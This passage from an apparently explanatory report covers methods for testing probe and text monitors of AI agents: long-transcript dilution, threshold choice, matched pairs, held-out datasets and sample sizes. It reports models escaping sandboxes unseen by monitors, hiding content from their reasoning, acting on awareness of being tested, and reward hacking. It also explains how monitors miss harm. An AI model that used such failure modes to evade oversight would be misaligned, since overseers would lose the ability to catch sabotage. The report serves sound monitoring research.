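In the long condition, the monitor misses many more attacks, but its AUROC is unchanged and a new threshold restores the original miss rate. The extra text has lowered all the scores by about the same amount, so the probe and the pooling rule still work and only the threshold is wrong.

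In the middle condition, a new threshold helps but leaves many misses, so the pooled scores have lost information. The developer can find out where by comparing the token scores inside the harmful action with those in the short transcript. If they are just as high, the pooling rule has diluted them. If they are lower, the surrounding text has changed the activations, and a different pooling rule is unlikely to be enough.

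This check is easier to interpret if the harmless text is added only after the action. In an ordinary language model, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the token scores inside the action stay the same. Any drop in detection then comes from how the monitor combines those scores. If the monitor instead reads the answer to a question at the end of the transcript, the drop comes from how well the model's attention carries information from the action to that point.

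The harder condition adds no length, yet the AUROC falls sharply and the monitor makes more errors of both kinds. This suggests that the problem is the probe's direction, which apparently responds to data leaving the company whether or not the user approved it. To check whether the activations distinguish approved transfers from unapproved ones, the developer can train a new probe on some of the harder pairs and test it on the others. If it succeeds, better training examples may solve the problem. If several kinds of probe fail, the developer should try other layers or tokens, or another kind of monitor.

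With many steps, the monitor is as accurate on each action as before, but its false alarms add up. Limiting false alarms to 1% of episodes raises the miss rate to 39%. In this case, the developer has to accept more false alarms, accept more misses, or find a probe that separates the actions better.

An AUROC well below 0.5 in any condition would suggest that the direction has reversed, as it did in Gemma's role-play about chakras. The developer should then repeat the test in the same context with pairs on other subjects, because the reversal may be limited to the subject of the conversation.

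Changes that are harmless on their own may also cause failures together. If the monitor passes every condition but still fails on real tasks, the next step is to combine the changes two at a time. Four changes give only six combinations. With 400 pairs, a measured miss rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

### Padded prompts and real long tasks

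Padding a short transcript with harmless text isolates the effect of length well, but the result may not apply to natural work because the padded test can be too easy. In the long Gemini prompts, for example, a request for a cyberattack stands out from the unrelated code around it. In a real session, the harmful action may use the same files and commands as the rest of the work.

Padding can also make the test too hard. An agent that plans sabotage may first search for passwords or check its access, and a monitor could use those steps as clues, but unrelated text contains none. Unrelated text can also change the activations in ways that a coherent task would not, so the monitor may fail on an input that nobody would ever produce.

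Inserting harmful actions into real sessions keeps the context realistic, but the agent might not have taken those actions at that point. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes such a test of a text monitor that allows or blocks the next action of Anthropic's coding agent. The testers inserted failures of different severity into real coding sessions, and also used existing benchmarks and attacks that developed during a session.

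A developer who has long, naturally occurring harmful episodes can shorten them instead of padding short ones. The developer keeps the user's instructions and the harmful action, and removes more and more of the work in between. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of such actions in episodes of 200,000 tokens. If it misses 5% after the developer has cut the transcripts to 2,000 tokens, the long context caused most of the misses. If it still misses 38%, the actions themselves are hard to recognise, and a padding test would have led the developer to fix the wrong problem. The developer needs to check that the cuts have not removed the information that makes the action harmful, such as a rule in a file the agent read earlier.

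### When length or step number gives away the answer

A probe can score well in a test by detecting something that happens to accompany harm. An agent with a hidden task, for example, has more to do and may take more steps, so the probe could be detecting length. Labeling can also link harm to a step's position in the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the first harmful step and all later ones as harmful, so steps labeled harmful tend to come late.

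This effect could give a detector that only counted steps an AUROC of 0.83 if the test had equal numbers of clean and harmful episodes, all with 20 steps, and the harm always began at step 11. A probe trained on agent episodes labelled this way could learn to count steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were never trained on such labels, so they could benefit only if their scores happened to rise during an episode.

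To control for length and position, the developer should compare each harmful step with harmless steps at the same position in clean episodes of similar length. The developer should also report the AUROC of a classifier that uses only episode length and step number. If this classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the test has not shown that the probe detects harm.

A developer who tries to repair a monitor by adding a question or a reminder also needs a control, because the extra words may change the scores regardless of their meaning. David and Fomin therefore compared their instructions with irrelevant text of similar length, such as a remark about how much of the planet the ocean covers. On Llama, the irrelevant text made almost no difference to the average AUROC. On Gemma 4, it raised the average by 0.013, while the instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised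 it by 0.032, so some of the gain on Gemma may have come from adding any text.

### When the topic stands in for harm

If most harmful examples mention malware and most harmless ones are about cooking, a probe can succeed by recognising the topic. Matched pairs make this impossible. *The Entanglement Wall* matches each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to prepare it for an attack.

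The probes' AUROCs fell sharply on these pairs, even though the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of them. Suppose the harmless and harmful requests score 1 and 2 in one pair, and 4 and 5 in another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that catches the harmful request with a score of 2 also flags the harmless one with a score of 4. A developer who reported only the ranking within pairs would miss this problem.

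The study also ran two classifiers that used only the frequency of words or short strings of letters. Their AUROCs on the broad test were 0.976 and 0.987, nearly as high as those of the activation probes, but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A high AUROC on the broad test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects more than vocabulary. These classifiers take very little compute, and a developer can run them on any collection of transcripts.

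Training probes on the matched pairs largely solved the problem for the three models tested. These probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on pairs left out of training and at least 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. So the activations contained the distinction, but the original training examples had not taught the probes to use it.

However, the pairs were not perfectly matched. Word-based classifiers trained on them reached AUROCs of about 0.95, so differences in wording remained. A language model that checked the pairs judged the two requests similar in form in only 72% of them. Every request was a single message in English, and none in the main collection was longer than 64 tokens. To test a monitor for long tasks, a developer would need pairs of whole episodes that have the same files, tools and number of steps, and differ only in whether the user authorised the decisive action.

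### When every data set has its own quirks

Examples from one collection often share a format or recurring phrases. If a collection is split between the training and test data, a probe can do well by recognising the collection. David and Fomin cite earlier work in which such probes reached over 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction.

Leaving out whole data sets prevents this. The researchers used 13 data sets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. They trained each probe without one data set, then tested whether it ranked that data set's malicious prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. An earlier study by Fomin found that AUROCs were 0.08 to 0.16 lower with this method than with an ordinary random split.

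The results also varied greatly between collections. On Llama without added instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 78% of the malicious prompts in one collection and 5% in another. Developers should report the result for every held-out collection, because an average would hide a result as low as 5%.

This control doesn't replace matched pairs, because the shared pool included many ordinary chats and a probe that recognised dangerous topics could still do well on a new collection. For agents, a developer could leave out whole types of task, such as all database work, or all episodes from one testing environment. David and Fomin did not test multi-turn conversations or tool calls, and they call extending their results to such inputs "a conjecture, not a result".

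### When another model wrote the text

When researchers replay another model's transcripts through the monitored model, the activations may differ from those it would produce while writing its own text. A probe can use this difference to predict the label. For example, if the monitored model wrote the harmless steps and another model wrote the harmful ones, the probe may detect the change of author rather than the harm.

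To control for this, the developer can also have the second model write harmless steps and insert them in the same places. If the probe flags those steps as often as the harmful ones, it is detecting the insertion. The developer can also measure how improbable each step is under the monitored model. If improbability alone separates harmful from harmless steps, the developer needs better transcripts for the test.

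Some episodes should also come from the monitored model itself, with the same tasks and tools as the replayed ones. There may be too few to measure a precise miss rate, but a large difference from the replayed results would show that those results can't be trusted. The source of the attacks matters for text monitors as well. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Tests of lie detectors also need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote.

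### How many clean episodes a test needs

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its true rate is *p* per episode, the chance of no alarms in *n* independent clean episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so with 95% confidence,

*false positive rate < about 3 / n*

After 300 clean episodes without an alarm, the alarm rate could still be 1%. To claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 clean episodes if none raises an alarm, or about 4,700 if one does.

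Steps can't simply replace episodes in this calculation. If a developer tests 3,000 independent clean steps and sees no alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.1% per step, which would give a false alarm in about 10% of clean 100-step episodes. The evidence is even weaker if the steps come from only 30 episodes and alarms tend to occur together.

The rule also applies to misses. A monitor that catches all 30 harmful episodes in a test may still miss 10% of harmful episodes in use. Harmful episodes are usually much harder to obtain than clean ones, so miss rates tend to be less certain than false-alarm rates. To collect enough clean episodes, a developer can run the monitor silently on ordinary work and have people review only the episodes that would have raised an alarm.

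Even a large sample supports a claim only about cases like those in it. Three of the five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* raised none on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to provoke false alarms. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.2% on their false-alarm rate, and the study's slightly stricter method gives 1.5%. The same three probes flagged most of the harmless twins, which were a different kind of prompt, so the limit did not apply to them.

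### What developers disclose

Developers' public accounts of monitoring in 2026 mostly concern text monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies, in which these monitors flag parts of agents' transcripts for people to review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this kind of monitoring to most internal use of its most capable agents. Outsiders can learn from this how much of the work Anthropic monitors, but a monitor can check every episode and still miss harm in the long ones.

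Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, with sections on tests of the monitors and on their limitations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the classifiers protecting its public models have a wide safety margin against misuse in hacking, and that the company accepted that some harmless requests would be blocked. The card's summary doesn't give an error rate.

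Anthropic has published figures for a different method, in which Claude writes a short assessment of each conversation after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. Like a probe, the method reuses computation from the conversation, but it produces written text. The headline figures don't separate long conversations from short ones. They also measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include harm that both missed.

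The main exception is the Gemini probe study, which reports error rates for internal monitors on long padded prompts but not on long agent episodes.

### What outside evaluators test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also deals mainly with text monitors. In one experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控?* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused and applies to a version with its safeguards turned off.

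Complexity sometimes helped the monitor in these tests, as it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Recent models had improved at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A long task can therefore give a text monitor more chances to detect a model that is hiding something, although the tests on long transcripts show that the monitor may miss those chances.

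Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has proposed that evaluators working inside AI companies test developers' claims about their monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six such claims. The first three are that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. To test the second claim for long tasks, an evaluator would need per-episode miss rates, reported separately for episodes of different lengths. The post is mainly about monitors built from language models, but these claims could apply equally to probes.

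Apollo Research has begun a related project, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study, among other questions, whether a model's reasoning about undermining oversight would be detectable. Apollo has also argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

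Anthropic uses internal signals when it examines models before release. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript. A judge then rates how strongly a state, such as awareness of being tested, affected the model's choices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for such awareness. Because this review uses finished transcripts, it doesn't show how well a probe would work as an alarm during a long task.

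The most relevant outside work on internal monitors is *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Its researchers used simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in model activations that corresponds to cheating. They built probes to detect it in agents working on common benchmarks, and report that the probes caught cases that monitors reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

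Goodfire's researchers found cheating in 50% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. That can leave few clean runs for measuring false alarms. If 96% of 1,000 runs involve cheating, only 40 are clean, and even a probe that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 7% per run.
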